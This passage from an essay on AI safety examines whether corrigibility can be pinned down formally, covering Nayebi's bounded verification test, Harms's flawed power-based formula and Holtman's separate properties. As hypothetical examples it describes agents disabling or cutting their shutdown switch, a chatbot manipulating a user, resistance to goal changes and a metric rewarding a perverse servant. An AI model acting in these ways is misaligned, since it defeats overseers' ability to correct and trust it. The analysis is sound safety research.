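Nayebi avoids undecidability by asking only whether the agent will violate corrigibility within a fixed number of steps. If finitely many things can happen at each step, a program can check every possible history. Computability then doesn't prevent a squeeze, but the informal notion has changed to being corrigible for, say, the next 1,000 steps. An agent that will disable its off switch at step 1,001 meets this definition. That may be good enough if the operators wipe and restart the agent every 1,000 steps and it can't leave instructions or copies of itself behind.

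Checking every history can take far too long. With ten possible events at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ histories. Nayebi argues that a randomised test can decide the question quickly without revealing the model's weights or its users' data to the inspector.

The test in Nayebi's proof runs the agent many times, adds noise to protect privacy, and passes the agent if the estimated rate of violations is below a quarter. But Nayebi's definition of safety requires a rate of zero. An agent that violates corrigibility once in a thousand runs would almost always pass if the test used enough runs to average out the noise.

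The test works if nothing about the agent or its environment is random, because the violation rate is then either 0 or 1. Otherwise, sampling can only show that violations are probably rare. Even without privacy noise, it takes about three million runs with no violations to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million.

### Cases that people judge differently

Even where a closing theorem is possible, the two informal premises need support. Dean and Kurokawa note that Kreisel took for granted that mathematicians agreed about which inferences were valid. People don't agree in this way about corrigibility. For example, Thorstad's and Thornley's definitions differ on whether an agent that urges its operators to switch it off is corrigible.

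The AI safety researcher Max Harms describes another doubtful case. On Monday, a man wants to feel like exercising on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI to change his motivation. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should follow the man's instructions and not act on that desire. Someone who thinks a corrigible AI does whatever its user wants might say it should help him, or at least ask which desire matters more.

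An agent that cuts the wire to its shutdown button so that it can keep working is clearly not corrigible. One could build a wide condition from such clear cases alone, as Smith did with countermodels in the natural numbers. That was enough for Smith because every argument that isn't derivable has a countermodel of that kind. Nobody has a comparable way to reduce every failure of corrigibility to a clear case like the cut wire. For example, a chatbot can talk its user out of ending the conversation without tampering with any hardware.

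### Conditions that refer to people's values

Carey and Everitt's narrow condition depends on what is good for the human. Definitions of manipulation often refer to people's values too, since changing someone's values is one way to manipulate them. Harms tried penalizing an AI for the difference between the values people would probably have if it acted and those they would have if it did nothing.

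Harms acknowledges that this is too strict. It would discourage an AI from discussing the history of philosophy, because the discussion might change someone's values in a way they would welcome. It could also stop an AI from protecting people. If an advertiser were about to persuade someone to value gambling and the AI blocked the advertisement, by this measure it would be altering the person's values, because those values would have changed if the AI had done nothing.

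A corrigible AI therefore need not leave people's values as they would otherwise have been, but its influence on them must be legitimate. One could define legitimate influence as the kind people would endorse, but successful manipulation can also change what they endorse.

Kreisel's broader method of informal rigour would let someone introduce "legitimate influence" without defining it, state some principles about it, and see what follows. But as Dean and Kurokawa point out, the premises of a squeezing argument connect the informal notion directly to precise ones. So anyone who wanted to use legitimate influence in the narrow or wide condition would first have to define it or squeeze it separately.

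### One notion or several?

Harms thinks corrigibility is a single, fairly simple property. A corrigible agent works to give the people in charge of it the power to find and fix its flaws. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility the overriding objective of AI models. Obedience, openness and willingness to be modified would then follow from that one aim.

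These traits seem to depend on one another. People control whether an agent shuts down only if it tells them what they need to know and keeps its controls working. A flaw in its reasoning could undermine both, so people also need to be able to repair the agent. Hudson links two of the traits more directly by treating shutdown as a special case of changing an agent's goal, where the new goal is to shut down immediately.

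Harms also proposed a formal measure, based on how much power people have over what happens. The formula uses two sets of values, v and v′, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It first measures how good the result is by the standards of v when a person who holds v′ mistakenly acts as someone with v would. It then subtracts a baseline, which is how good the result is by the standards of v when the person holds v′ and acts on it. The formula is meant to reward an AI for responding to what people do rather than to its own guess about what they want.

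Suppose a queen's favourite food is either pizza or cake, with equal probability. Her favourite is worth 1 to her, the other is worth 0, and gruel is worth −1. An obedient servant brings whatever she orders, so a mistaken order for v's favourite yields 1. The baseline is ½, because v and v′ have the same favourite half the time. The obedient servant scores 1 − ½ = ½.

Another servant can read the queen's mind, and brings gruel whenever her order matches her real taste and otherwise brings what she ordered. The randomly chosen order matches half the time, so it yields 0 on average. In the baseline the order always matches, which yields −1. This servant scores 0 − (−1) = 1, twice as much as the obedient one. In ordinary life the queen orders what she likes, so she would get gruel every day.

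Harms found this flaw about a year after publishing the formula and now regards it as a cautionary tale. Harms had warned from the start that the formula was surely wrong in some way, and still thinks corrigibility is a single property worth aiming for. The formula's failure doesn't refute that view, but a squeezing argument needs formal conditions, and this formula can't serve as the narrow one.

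Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, works with separate formal properties. In 2019, Holtman listed six, five of them from Soares and colleagues, and designed an agent that provably has all six under stated conditions. Holtman later surveyed how researchers use the word "corrigibility" and now mostly avoids it in technical work because it has so many meanings. An agent could fit some of these meanings but not others. For example, it might ask excellent questions that help people clarify their goals, but resist every change to its own goals.

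Holtman's agent stops when anything presses its stop button, even a falling rock. Holtman prefers this design because a system that tried to distinguish people from rocks might make a mistake in an emergency. The design is sensible, but corrigibility doesn't require stopping for rocks. An agent that kept working after a rock hit its button, but stopped as soon as a person told it to, would still seem corrigible.

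The agent that asks good questions but resists change doesn't refute Harms, who can say that it isn't corrigible. Harms only needs the traits to have a common source in agents that *are* corrigible. If Holtman is right that there are several properties, researchers could try to squeeze each one. If they succeeded, the combination of those properties would have an exact extension too. But to identify the combination with corrigibility, they would have to know that the list of properties was complete, and Holtman describes it as open-ended.

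Kreisel's reply to doubts like these was that a first look at a traditional notion almost always reveals ambiguities, so people expect them never to end, but a few distinctions are often enough. Research on information flow supports him, since much of the disagreement came down to whether intermediaries may pass on what they haven't seen.

It is less clear that a few distinctions will be enough for corrigibility. We have to decide whether it covers modification as well as shutdown, whether it requires active help or only tolerance, whether it forbids manipulation about unrelated matters, and whether it applies when little is at stake. If these four choices are independent, they already allow sixteen notions of corrigibility.

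### Is the narrow condition enough?

For protection alone, the narrow condition is enough. If everything that meets it is corrigible, developers can build systems that meet it and ignore the wide one. If the domain includes every program, they have no alternative, because every sound checker that always gives an answer rejects some agents that would never have misbehaved. Many programming languages similarly reject some harmless programs in order to exclude a whole class of errors.

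But the wide condition helps people find out whether the narrow one is sufficient. In the chatbot example, the wide condition's ban on manipulation exposed the problem with Carey and Everitt's wording of vigilance.

A bracket is also useful without a closing theorem, because it sorts systems into corrigible, not corrigible and undecided. With obedience as the wide condition and Nayebi's wording of vigilance in the narrow one, two of the eight chatbot policies are corrigible, four are not, and two are undecided. With only the narrow condition, the undecided policies would fail along with the four that are not corrigible. A developer whose system failed wouldn't know whether it was dangerous or the test was too strict.

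### Is an explication enough?

Carnap asked only that an explication be similar to the old notion, exact, fruitful and simple. Computer scientists successfully use polynomial time as an explication of efficient computation in this sense, so alignment researchers might reasonably settle for a good explication of corrigibility or honesty.

A definition that differs from the intended property can be dangerous if developers train an AI system to score well on it, because training favours whatever scores well, whether or not it has the property. Harms's formula looks like a reasonable explication because it ranks an obedient servant above one who ignores the queen's orders. But it ranks the servant who brings gruel above both, so training on the formula would favour that servant. By contrast, counting an algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps as feasible does little harm, because nobody is likely to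 choose an algorithm for being slow.

An explication is therefore safer for measuring systems than for training them. It would be a safe training target if its only errors were to exclude some corrigible systems. But knowing that would require knowing that the explication is a sufficient condition for corrigibility, which is the narrow half of a squeezing argument.

### What AI provers can contribute

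AI systems now prove major theorems and verify software on a large scale. If someone wrote down plausible narrow and wide conditions for honesty, an AI might well prove that every system meeting the wide condition also meets the narrow one, or find a counterexample. For now, the counterexamples may be more useful. Few people had checked Harms's formula closely before its flaw was found, and an AI could have looked for the flaw by searching for the policy with the highest score.

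An AI can prove that a chatbot meets a definition of vigilance, but it can't prove an informal premise, such as the claim that a chatbot is corrigible if it frightens a careless user into paying attention. It can argue for the premise, and people may find the argument convincing. But they can't simply take the AI's word if the squeeze is meant to establish whether that same AI is honest.
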